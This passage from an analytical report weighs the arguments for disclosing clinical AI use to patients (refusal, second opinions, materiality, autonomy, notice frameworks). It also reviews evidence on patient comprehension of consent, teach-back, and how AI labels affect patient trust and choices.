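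Hatherley objects that this right would let patients refuse far too much. For decades, Americans have had rational worries about managed care, in which insurers control costs by restricting treatment, but they have no right to care outside it. He also thinks the right would become impractical. As manufacturers build AI into X-ray machines, MRI scanners and heart monitors, a hospital might have to run parallel systems with and without it. This would take money from other patients' care, possibly to provide a worse service.

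The worry about parallel systems is weaker because Ploug and Holm do not extend the right to AI inside equipment. A patient could insist that a doctor make the diagnosis, but not that the scanner contain no AI. The work of accommodating a refusal would then vary a great deal between tools. A radiologist who already reads every mammogram could easily read one without the software's marks. If Mr Park had refused the sepsis software, his nurses would have had to keep using the older calculator for him, and a hospital can't easily maintain two routines on one ward.

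The comparison with managed care is harder to answer, and a narrower right might be easier to defend. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) starts from the position that autonomy doesn't give patients an unrestricted say over the tools a clinician thinks with, but it finds stronger grounds for refusal when a patient objects to sending her data to an outside company, has experienced discrimination, or doubts that anyone has tested the model in people like her. These grounds concern the patient's own care, so they wouldn't turn every political worry into a reason to refuse treatment.

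Even a narrow right would worry some of the people who have to honour it. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture, and whether they should use one they thought wrong if the patient insisted. Patient advocates in the same study wanted notice at the point of care, especially for diagnoses, treatment plans and messages. A hospital could give this notice without letting patients veto or choose the software.

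Whatever its political value, refusal is a poor way to catch errors, as Ploug and Holm acknowledge. It leaves the tool uncorrected, and the patient loses any benefit the tool would have given her. As AI improves, patients will lose more by refusing, and they may start to agree out of habit. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from another AI system if it were independent enough of the first.

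The made-up mammography software described earlier shows what this could achieve. In 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the software misses six cancers and flags about 500 healthy women. If a second system with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes also checked every scan, and a flag from either counted, the two together would miss fewer than one cancer but flag about 970 healthy women. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a faint tumour that one system misses is likely to be hard for the other to detect.

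A second opinion is much closer to oversight than a refusal is, because it can show that a particular result is wrong. But patients would need more than notice to use it well. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients who contest an AI diagnosis should know what data the system uses, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between software and staff. They also still support consent. Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later commentary, with Ploug as lead author, that calls for rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent.

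### Material information

Of the four arguments, only the materiality argument implies that silence is in itself a failure of informed consent. Findley, Woods and colleagues (2020) defend it in *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. As Hatherley explains their position, information is likely to be material if disclosing it would change the decisions of a substantial number of patients. Findley and her co-authors conclude that the use of AI would pass this test, because many people have strong feelings about AI and algorithm aversion is common.

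Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with the other influences on a doctor's judgment. A recommendation may depend on half-remembered lectures, habits learned from colleagues, journal articles and how the last 30 patients fared. Doctors don't list these influences, and patients would find it odd if they did. On Cohen's best reading of American law, doctors will generally not be liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. Hatherley uses the same comparison to argue that they have no moral duty to mention it.

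Stein and colleagues reply that AI differs from a colleague or a textbook because it is hard to explain, the evidence that it helps is inconsistent, and it usually prompts an action instead of just providing information. They add that it tends to reach clinicians without their asking for it. Some of this is also true of older software. Stanford Health Policy gives the example of automatic readers of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which doctors do not usually discuss with patients. Stein and colleagues rely more heavily on patients saying they want to know. That is a good reason to tell them, but people can want information that would not change their decisions.

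Cohen allows for exceptions. If a doctor chose a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, any reasonable patient would want to know. Cohen thinks black-box AI is more like aspirin, even though the doctor can't explain its advice, because a doctor can have good reason to believe that a drug works without knowing why. This reasoning would require doctors to disclose their reliance on AI when they lack such a reason, for example because no regulator has reviewed the tool.

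Cohen also sees a somewhat stronger case for disclosure when the AI plays an unusually large role in the decision, or when a hospital adopted it to cut costs rather than to improve care. And a doctor who falsely denied using AI when a patient asked might well violate the law of informed consent. A duty to answer truthfully would protect patients who care about AI without burdening everyone else, but, as Cohen says, few patients will know to ask.

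Hatherley also challenged the prediction that patients would change their decisions. In 2024 he knew of evidence that people avoid algorithms, but none that they avoid doctors who use them. A 2025 experiment has since found an aversion to such doctors. This removes one of his objections, but the aversion would still have to be strong enough to change real decisions about care.

Finally, Hatherley objects that patients' reactions can't settle what doctors ought to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality. The legal test concerns a reasonable patient, and he doubts that a reasonable patient would change her decision because of an irrational bias against algorithms.

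The comparison with homophobia goes too far, because a doctor's software affects the diagnosis and a doctor's sexuality does not. Some patients also have reason to be wary. Avoiding software is a bias only if the software does better, and a woman whose clinic has told her nothing about it cannot know whether it does. If she saw the tool's results in women like her and still refused software that clearly finds more cancers, with no other reason for refusing, the law need not honour her preference by making every doctor announce AI. If the results would change her mind, they were the material information.

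So the 2025 experiment gives little support to the materiality argument for notice. The argument is stronger for telling patients about tools with weak or missing evidence, because patients have reason to be cautious about them. Even there, Cohen asks why lawmakers would use consent law to push developers towards better evidence when they could require it directly.

### Autonomy and built-in values

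Software can favour outcomes the patient would not have chosen. Hatherley mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which prioritised treatments likely to prolong life over those likely to preserve its quality. A patient with advanced cancer may want the opposite. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses meant to keep blood sugar tightly controlled, which can raise the risk of dangerously low levels. Setting the threshold for an alert also involves a value judgment.

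Those who defend disclosure on grounds of autonomy fear that these choices will displace the patient's own. They also worry that a doctor who relies on black-box AI will be unable to explain why a patient has one condition and not another. Ploug and Holm add that explaining a diagnosis is partly a moral task, because the doctor has to judge what each patient can understand and what she needs to know to choose.

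Hatherley replies that AI which only assists a doctor leaves the choice with the doctor and patient. If the doctor knows which outcomes the software favours, the two can discuss the options as usual. Textbooks contain values too, and doctors don't announce which textbooks they have read. Disclosure also doesn't supply the missing explanation, because a doctor who admits to using a black box can still say only that the AI recommended the treatment.

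Much depends on whether the doctor has this information, and developers often share too little to provide it. An alert system can also affect care before the doctor and patient talk. In Mello's sepsis example, a patient with an estimated risk of 24%, just under the threshold, triggers no alert, and nobody asks her whether she would have accepted more false alarms in return for an earlier warning.

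A patient taking insulin needs her doctor to tell her that the recommended dose favours tight blood sugar control over avoiding dangerous lows, and to ask which matters more to her. She would not learn about this choice from hearing that the hospital uses AI. Doctors should discuss it with her whether the recommendation came from software, a textbook or a colleague. The autonomy argument therefore supports better discussion of treatment, sometimes including a mention of AI, more than a separate duty to tell patients about AI.

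### Consent, notice or neither

Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu (2025) take a middle position on tools that have human oversight. They propose that hospitals ask two questions about each tool:

- **How great is the risk of physical harm?** This depends on the risk posed by the tool, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the harm could be.
- **Does the patient have a meaningful opportunity to act?** She may be able to opt out, or to change her behaviour in ways that serve her interests.

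Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary, sets out how the answers determine what a patient hears. If both the risk and the opportunity to act are high, the hospital should seek consent. If only one is high, it should give notice. If both are low, it need do neither. Applying the questions to three tools shows how much depends on the hospital's own judgment:

| Tool | Risk of physical harm | Opportunity to act | Result |
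|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted message that a doctor reviews | Usually low | High, because the patient can question something odd | Notice |
| Sepsis alert | High if nurses are unlikely to catch a missed case | Low, because patients typically cannot opt out | Notice |
| Mammogram software | High if the radiologist is likely to miss what the software misses | High only if the clinic offers an opt-out | Consent with an opt-out, notice without one |

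Mello and her co-authors recommend telling patients when AI has drafted an email, because patients who know this may be more willing to question the message. California's law exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed, so their framework would give many patients in California information that the law does not require.

The framework calls for telling patients about the sepsis alert, even though a patient like Mr Park could do almost nothing with the information. It also lets a hospital leave patients uninformed if the hospital believes its nurses will nearly always catch what the software misses, because that belief lowers the estimated risk.

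A more serious problem in the mammogram example is that a clinic could reduce its duty to patients by taking away their choice. A clinic that lets women decline high-risk software would have to ask for their consent, while one that gives them no choice would owe them only notice. Mello, Char and Xu could avoid this by asking whether a hospital could reasonably offer an opt-out, not just whether it does.

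*Consent All the Way Down* objects that the framework relies on humans to catch errors while acknowledging that automation bias may prevent this. It also doubts that patients would catch them. Mello and her co-authors suggest that a daughter who knows AI wrote her mother's nursing summary might log on and look for mistakes, but elsewhere they worry that hospital patients already have too much information to absorb. The daughter would need time, access to the record and enough medical knowledge to recognise a mistake. This doubt seems too pessimistic about simple errors, since she may well know which medicines her mother takes, but fair about most other errors.

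The same commentary questions whether hospitals can rate the risk of their tools. It cites a 2025 CHIME Foundation survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that can't measure the risk has an incentive to put a tool in the category that requires no action. The commentary favours having competent intermediaries evaluate AI on patients' behalf, but acknowledges that these do not yet exist in healthcare.

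Mello proposes that when patients should be told about a tool, they learn what it does, roughly how it works and what part the clinician plays. Mello would also have them told why the hospital believes the tool improves care, how the hospital monitors its performance, including in different groups, and whether they have a choice. Patients would learn far more than they do from the Texas form, but not how often the tool is wrong. For example, a woman could be told that her clinic monitors its mammogram software but not what the monitoring has found.

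### Acknowledging AI without a veto

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) proposes a simpler duty. Under the Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, doctors would have to acknowledge AI when it is more than a background tool and contributes meaningfully to a judgment about diagnosis or treatment. They would not have to explain the technology, let the patient veto it or offer care from humans alone. Rodriguez bases the rule on the patient's right to know who or what exercised authority over her care.

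The legal argument is that AI's involvement is itself material under the reasonable-patient standard of Canterbury v. Spence. Rodriguez points out that courts already care about who makes or carries out medical decisions, for example when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for interpretation. This argument avoids Cohen's comparison with textbooks by treating AI more like a member of the medical team.

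Cohen considered a similar argument and was unsure about it. In Perna v. Pirozzi, a New Jersey court found a breach of informed consent where someone other than the agreed surgeon operated. Cohen thinks the comparison between AI and a substitute surgeon is strongest when AI completely takes the doctor's place, and weaker when its output is one of several things the doctor considers. He also notes that the consent cases mostly involve surgery, where patients may more strongly expect a particular person to do the work. Rodriguez's rule would therefore be easiest to defend for a scan that a doctor signs off without really examining, and harder to defend for one that a radiologist reads carefully before looking at the software's marks.

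Deciding what counts as meaningful participation would be hard in practice. Rodriguez observes that AI in radiology can determine which scans doctors see first and shape their first impressions, so it may influence a diagnosis that the radiologist sincerely considers her own. A silent sepsis alert is even harder to classify, because there is no recommendation to acknowledge.

### Safety check or respect

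The positions differ in what they expect disclosure to achieve:

| Position | Main purpose of telling the patient |
|---|---|
| Kiener's duty to disclose risks | Both: she can avoid a harm, and her consent is valid |
| Ploug and Holm's right to refuse | Respect for her as a citizen, with some protection from errors |
| Ploug and Holm's right to a second opinion | Safety check |
| Findley and colleagues' materiality test | Respect for her decision |
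| The autonomy argument | Respect for her values |
| Mello, Char and Xu's framework | Safety check where she can act on the information, otherwise mainly respect |
| Rodriguez's duty to acknowledge AI | Respect |

Hatherley argues that dangerous tools should be fixed or withdrawn. This objection is strongest against disclosure as a safety check, because a hospital can usually do more about a faulty system than a patient can. It is weaker against Rodriguez, who could accept that a tool is safe and still think the patient should know about it. If doctors owe patients this information out of respect, they would owe it even if warned patients never caught an error. But a sentence in the registration papers would not be enough, because a patient who does not realise that AI took part in her diagnosis is no better informed than one whose doctor never mentioned it.

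## Do patients understand the risks they are told about?

Most evidence on whether patients understand risks comes from clinical trials of drugs, vaccines and other treatments. Participants in these trials usually hear far more about risks than a patient whose clinic mentions AI in its registration papers. If many participants still misunderstand the risks, patients who get a short AI disclosure are unlikely to understand them any better.

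### What people take from a consent form

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that questioned trial participants, or the parents of children in trials, about the terms of the research. The last column of the table gives the plausible range for the true average.

| What people had to know | Share who understood | 95% interval |
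|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The name of at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| What randomisation is | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

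About three-quarters of participants knew that they could leave the trial, but little more than half could name a single risk or understood randomisation, which means that chance decides who gets which treatment. An AI system's error rate is more like randomisation than like the simple permission to leave, because it too is a fact about a process that patients don't see.

Fewer people could name a risk if they were critically ill, if the questions were open-ended, or if more time had passed before researchers asked. A patient who hopes to catch an AI error faces similar difficulties, because nobody shows her a list of possible failures when her result arrives, and she may be very unwell.

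Understanding did not improve over 30 years, despite many attempts to make consent better. Tam and colleagues suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, investigators may have made too little effort, understanding may have reached its limit, or the data could not show a modest improvement.

Some people never read the consent form. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes a study in an emergency department where a research assistant first explained a survey about partner violence. Only 53% of those who agreed to take part read the two-page form, and most of the readers spent less than a minute on it. Skimming may be sensible when people are only asked to answer a survey, but a notice about AI among the registration papers probably looks just as routine.

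*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, a newer meta-analysis by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), also found that most participants understood their freedom to withdraw. It found that 39.4% understood randomisation and only 4.8% understood placebos. Tam's estimate for placebos, nine years earlier, was 53.3%. Understanding is very unlikely to have fallen that far in nine years, so the two teams probably included different studies or weighted them differently. Both ranked placebos and randomisation at or near the bottom, and this ranking is more reliable than either set of percentages.

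Results vary even more between individual studies. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested what participants knew and published the questions. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7% understood the side effects, while in a much larger study in Botswana, 87% to 94% understood the risks. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96% across studies. The reviewers conclude that only a small minority of patients understood risks and side effects, which is too strong given the results from Botswana.

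Nearly all of these questionnaires tested memory. The exception was an Italian study that let participants look up the answers in the consent form. About 97% of those who found the right passage understood the benefits, compared with about 35% of those who did not. A person can weigh a risk sensibly when deciding and later forget the details, so a low score on a memory test does not prove that the consent was invalid. Forgetting matters more if the purpose is oversight, because patients may be notified at registration, weeks before the AI produces its output.

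Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary care probably understand less than trial participants, because doctors may explain research more thoroughly than ordinary treatment. This is plausible for risks, but ordinary patients do not have to understand placebos or randomisation, so trial results could make them look more confused than they are.

### Feeling informed and being informed

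One study in the same review tested 105 people in rheumatology trials in Argentina on their knowledge of their trial. Just over half (51.4%) rated their knowledge as high, but only 14.3% scored high on the test. At least seven in ten of those who rated their knowledge as high therefore did not score high. Most participants (83.5%) recalled reading the whole consent form, so failure to read it can't explain most of the gap. Part of the gap may come from where the researchers set the threshold for a high score.

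In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a description of an invented diagnostic procedure and asked them eight multiple-choice questions about it. Participants answered an average of 6.81 questions correctly and rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5. However, these ratings were only moderately correlated with their scores (0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Scores also did not differ significantly between people who were willing to sign the consent form, those who were not, and those who said it would depend.

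These conditions were close to ideal. The participants were 32 years old on average, about 70% had a degree, and they answered online about a procedure they were not going to have. Older or sicker patients would probably do worse. Even in this group, a signature was weak evidence of how well someone had understood, and asking "do you understand?" would have been a rough guide at best. A patient who wrongly thinks she has understood a warning also has no reason to ask about it.

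### What improves understanding

A systematic review of trials published between 2008 and 2018 examined 60 attempts to improve consent for operations and other procedures. In each trial, some patients went through the usual consent process and others got something extra or different. The reviewers counted how often patients in the second group understood significantly more:

| Type of intervention | Number with a significant gain |
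|---|---|
| Written material | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Videos, pictures and models | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Several types combined | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Interactive digital programmes | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Discussion with a test and feedback, or teach-back | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Teach-back means asking patients to repeat the information in their own words and explaining again what they missed. A nurse who listens to the patient's version can notice misunderstandings that would go undetected if the patient only read a leaflet.

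But counting significant results is a weak way to compare methods, because significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the improvement. A trivial improvement can be significant in a large trial, and a useful one can fall short of significance in a small trial. Teach-back was also tested in only three trials. If it produced significant results no more often than written material, all three would still be significant about 8% of the time.

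The three successes were very different. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) describes a randomised trial at seven US hospitals for military veterans. It was the largest of the three, with 575 patients, but average comprehension rose only from 68.2% to 71.4%. In a Finnish trial with 100 patients awaiting back surgery, a nurse went through each patient's wrong answers by telephone. These patients later scored 21.6 out of 27, compared with 15.4 for the others, and most of the advantage remained after six months. In the third trial, on spinal injections, teach-back raised the average score from 5.5 to 7.4 out of 10, but just showing patients a set of diagrams raised it to 7.3.

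Pooling avoids some of these problems by estimating the size of the average gain and giving more weight to more precise studies. The reviewers could not pool the results because the trials measured understanding in too many different ways. They also judged that none of the 52 studies had a low risk of bias.

*The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care* pooled ten studies with 1,784 participants and found that video improved comprehension by 0.55 standard deviations over traditional methods. This means the average person who watched a video would do better than about 71% of those who did not. However, video had no significant advantage over a conversation with the doctor. In a more recent trial with young people, *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, the video group and the standard group had the same average score (25.4). *Comparative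 Effectiveness of eConsent* found 20 studies that compared electronic consent with paper, and none showed significantly lower overall understanding with the electronic version. Video and electronic forms can apparently replace paper without reducing understanding, and they often improve it, but there is little sign that they work better than a good conversation.

Some evidence supports teach-back outside the operating theatre too. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. The first 239 had the usual conversation with a doctor. The next 244 had the same conversation, and then a nurse asked them to repeat what they had heard about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and reasons to return. Immediately afterwards, 49% of the first group had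 a gap in their understanding of at least one topic, compared with 11.9% of the teach-back group. Two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%.

The immediate result overstates the benefit of teach-back, because these patients had just rehearsed the topics the researchers asked about. The later result is more informative and still shows a worthwhile gain, although it had begun to fade. Patients were not randomly assigned to the groups, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

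Few doctors seem to use the teach-back method routinely. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which 17% of trainee doctors in internal medicine regularly asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

A good score in these studies may not show that patients understand their alternatives. Of the 52 studies in the review of consent for procedures, 44 tested whether patients understood the risks, but only 16 tested whether they understood the alternatives. The reviewers suspect that this reflects a concern with avoiding malpractice claims more than with helping patients choose. The same imbalance would be serious in an AI disclosure, because a woman who is told that software can miss a cancer also needs to know that she could ask for another reading.

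### Why AI errors are harder to explain than surgical complications

A surgeon who warns of a 1% risk of paralysis is telling the patient how likely the operation is to harm her. An AI error rate describes a tool, and the patient has to work out what it means for her. The made-up mammography software described earlier misses six of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women. The risk can accurately be described as 10% of cancers missed, which sounds alarming, or as a 6 in 10,000 chance that a woman about to have a scan has a cancer the software will miss, which sounds reassuring.

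She cannot tell from either figure whether the AI makes her safer. She can avoid the surgical complication by refusing the operation, but refusing the software does not remove the risk of a missed cancer. The radiologist may catch some of the six cancers the software misses, but without the software might miss others that it finds. To judge that, she needs a comparison of care with and without the AI, which is harder to explain and may not exist for her clinic.

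Risks are harder to understand when they differ between groups. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests telling patients that a system is 97% accurate overall but may be less reliable in people over 75. A 78-year-old woman could repeat this accurately and still not know whether the system's accuracy at her age is 96% or 70%, whether the extra errors are missed diseases or false alarms, or whether a doctor working alone would do better with patients her age.

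Often nobody could tell a patient how often the software misses cancer in women like her. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 women belong to one ethnic group and have the same cancer rate as everyone else. About three of them will have cancer. If the software finds all three, its miss rate in this group appears to be zero, and if it misses one, the rate appears to be 33%. A clinic would need results from many more women before it could give a reliable figure.

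The clinic may also lack figures for its own patients as a whole and have only the developer's results from other hospitals, with different scanners and different patients. Performance can also drift after staff have printed the leaflet. Teach-back can therefore show that a patient has understood a number even when that number is wrong for the clinic. It would be honest to say "we do not know how often this is wrong here", but uncertainty is hard to explain. In a small US study of cancer trials covered by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, only 20% of participants understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks.

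### Has anyone tested an AI disclosure?

There is very little direct evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested what patients understood after being told how often, or for whom, a medical AI system fails.

The closest study, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), tested 94 members of the public on explanations of an AI's predictions. The tool, QCancer, estimates a person's risk of cancer from symptoms and other details. In one invented case, a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has trouble swallowing is given a 31.9% risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach. The explanation attaches a percentage to each factor, such as 30.8% for the swallowing problem and 28.7% for her age.

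Under the simpler of two methods in the study, each of these percentages shows how far the estimate of her risk would fall if that factor alone changed to a healthy baseline value. The other method averages over many combinations of changes. The percentages are easy to misread as shares of her risk, but here they cannot be, because those for the five factors that raised the risk add up to more than 110%.

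After reading both kinds of explanation, participants had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options. The reported odds correspond to about 24% correct answers for the simpler method and 32% for the other, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For the 69 medical students who took the same test, the figures were about 39% and 24%.

Members of the public nevertheless rated their understanding between 5.5 and 6.6 out of 10. They felt they understood the simpler method better as text than as a chart. They had clearly paid attention, since 72% correctly identified the most important factor in at least three of four cases, but they could do this by seeing which number was biggest, without knowing what the numbers meant.

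Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice test may have been too difficult. They also tested explanations rather than warnings, and people might find a plain statement about errors easier to understand. But a patient who wants to apply an error rate to her own result has to interpret a percentage in much the same way, and even medical students had trouble with that.

Much other research asks people whether they understood instead of testing them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions researchers have used. In one study, users of an AI tool called CORONET rated whether they understood "when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases". An overseer needs to know this, but agreeing with the statement shows only that a user feels confident. A proper test would describe several patients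 and ask which ones the tool was most likely to get wrong. A few studies in the review did set tasks, such as naming the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis, but these tasks were about how the AI reached its answer, not when it fails.

*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* reports five studies of AI robots that prepare intravenous drugs. People trusted the robots less than human staff, partly because they felt they understood what humans do, a feeling the researchers call an illusion. An informed consent procedure made people feel they understood the robots better, which raised their trust. The researchers present this as a solution to mistrust. For oversight, the result is mixed, because a patient who trusts a machine more without knowing more about its faults has less reason to check its work.

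People respond to what an AI disclosure contains. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients in New York about AI note-taking. With basic information, 81.6% agreed to it, but only 55.3% did after learning more about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved. This suggests the extra details mattered to them. However, the researchers did not test what patients had understood, so some may have refused because they misunderstood the details.

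### What teach-back for every AI tool would cost

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes adding teach-back to AI disclosure. The clinician would ask the patient to say what the AI adds and what its limits are, and the patient would then answer three questions to check her understanding. The proposal aims for at least 80% comprehension and allows 60 to 90 seconds for the main disclosure, but it includes no data from patients.

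The Dutch emergency study gives a better idea of how long teach-back takes. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge conversation, with a range from 21 seconds to almost nine minutes. Suppose a visit involves four AI tools: a scribe, an image reader, a risk predictor and a program that drafts a message about the results. The table shows how much time teach-back would add under three assumptions, including for a clinic that sees 20 such patients a day.

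| Assumption | One tool | Four tools | 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool takes as long as one of the four topics in the Dutch study | 25 seconds | 1 min 39 s | 33 minutes |
| Each tool takes the longest time in the proposal | 1 min 30 s | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Each tool needs a 30-second explanation and a full Dutch teach-back | 2 min 9 s | 8 min 36 s | 2 h 52 min |

The first row is probably too optimistic, since patients find it easier to repeat a diagnosis than to explain a subgroup error rate. The other two would take up much of a 20-minute appointment. One doctor in the study by Lawrence and colleagues considered consent with an explanation "a waste of time" when every second counts, even for a single tool. Patients might not want the extra minutes either, although those interviewed for *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted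 colonoscopy* disagreed about whether they wanted any written information.

Staff would also need to be able to answer patients' questions. According to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, many doctors struggled when patients asked where scribes store their data and who can see it. Questions about error rates in people over 75 would be even harder to answer.

Chatbots could do some of the explaining for doctors. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial in which patients who asked a chatbot their questions about a heart procedure understood the procedure's risks significantly better than those who had the usual consent conversation with a doctor. But if a chatbot explained how other AI tools can fail, somebody would have to check that its explanations were correct.

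A hospital could save more time by using teach-back only for tools whose output a patient can question. Spending two minutes on a sepsis alert that she can neither see nor refuse achieves little. For an AI-written summary of her visit, the nurse could skip the error rates and make sure she knows to call if it lists a medicine she does not take. That instruction resembles the advice on when to return to hospital in the Dutch study, which was the topic patients most often misunderstood and where teach-back helped most. Immediately after discharge, 41.3% of patients who had received that advice in the usual way had not fully understood it, compared with 8.1% after teach-back.

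## Does telling patients about AI change what they choose?

Patients can react to a notice about AI even if they don't understand it. They might book with another doctor, refuse the software, or say less while an AI scribe is recording. In some experiments, people learn only that AI is involved, as they would from the notices most laws require. In others, they also learn how well the AI performs and who checks it, which is closer to disclosing risk. The two kinds of information have quite different effects.

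### The effect of the word "AI"

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group saw an advertisement that did not mention AI. The other three saw versions saying the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

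| Advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly. People apparently reacted more to AI in general than to any particular danger, since software that handles paperwork is much less likely to harm a patient than software that chooses her treatment. Reis and his co-authors call the effects relatively small, and even the lowest-rated doctor scored above the scale's midpoint for willingness to book. An advertisement is also an odd place to learn that a doctor uses AI, because readers may wonder why the doctor would boast about it.

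Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a larger effect. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to seek the doctor's help was 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 when it said the doctor used AI moderately, and 0.30 when it said the doctor used AI extensively. On a five-point scale, these drops would be about 0.6 and 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the advertising experiment.

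One likely reason for the larger fall is that the description gave ChatGPT as its example of AI. Chen and Cui point out that patients may doubt the judgement of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot. That doubt is reasonable, especially when nobody has told patients how well the chatbot works, but it may not apply to an image reader that a hospital has tested.

A fourth group learned that Doctor M did not use AI, and their average intention rose to 0.63. Some people who heard nothing about AI may have suspected that the doctor used it. The statement may also have made avoiding AI seem like careful practice. Either way, a clinic could attract patients by advertising that it doesn't use AI, even if avoiding AI made its diagnoses worse.

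The aversion was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties, but weaker among people who often used AI. It may therefore have faded somewhat since 2024 as more people have become used to AI.

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) let people judge the AI's work, which neither earlier experiment did. The participants were 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. They read replies to invented patient messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had written the others. The researchers labelled each reply as written by a doctor or by AI, or left it unlabelled, and they made some of the labels deliberately false.

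Participants preferred the replies that AI had actually written, rating them 0.30 points higher on a five-point satisfaction scale. But labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as a doctor's, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. The practical difference was small, as 78% were satisfied with replies labelled as AI-written and 81% with unlabelled ones.

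The AI label had much the same effect whether a doctor or AI had written the text. It therefore seems to have lowered ratings generally, without helping participants tell good replies from bad ones. The seriousness of the topic made no significant difference either. Participants rated unlabelled replies about as highly as those labelled as a doctor's, which suggests that they assumed a doctor had written them. This is a good argument for telling patients about AI even if it slightly lowers satisfaction, because patients who aren't told seem to be left with a false belief. When the researchers asked which of five disclosures people liked best, the most popular credited the message to the doctor "with the support of automated tools" and did not use the term AI.

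Earlier experiments found the same effect for medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought it came from AI, even if they thought a doctor had also been involved. Differences in quality can't explain this, because the advice was the same. Outside an experiment, trusting AI advice less might be sensible if it is worse on average, but a patient who hears only the word "AI" can't tell whether it is.

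### The effect of learning how well the AI works

Patients' choices among real hospitals are poor evidence of which facts about AI matter to them. A hospital with excellent software may also have more doctors and a better reputation, so its popularity doesn't show which of these features patients value. Researchers can avoid this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which they invent options and vary the features of each at random.

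*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and going to a clinic where AI would make an initial diagnosis from a photograph. Each participant made six choices between two possible visits. In one example, the first visit had a clinician present and AI that was better than a specialist, but the AI lacked approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people. The second visit had FDA-approved AI that was about as good as a general practitioner, but no clinician.

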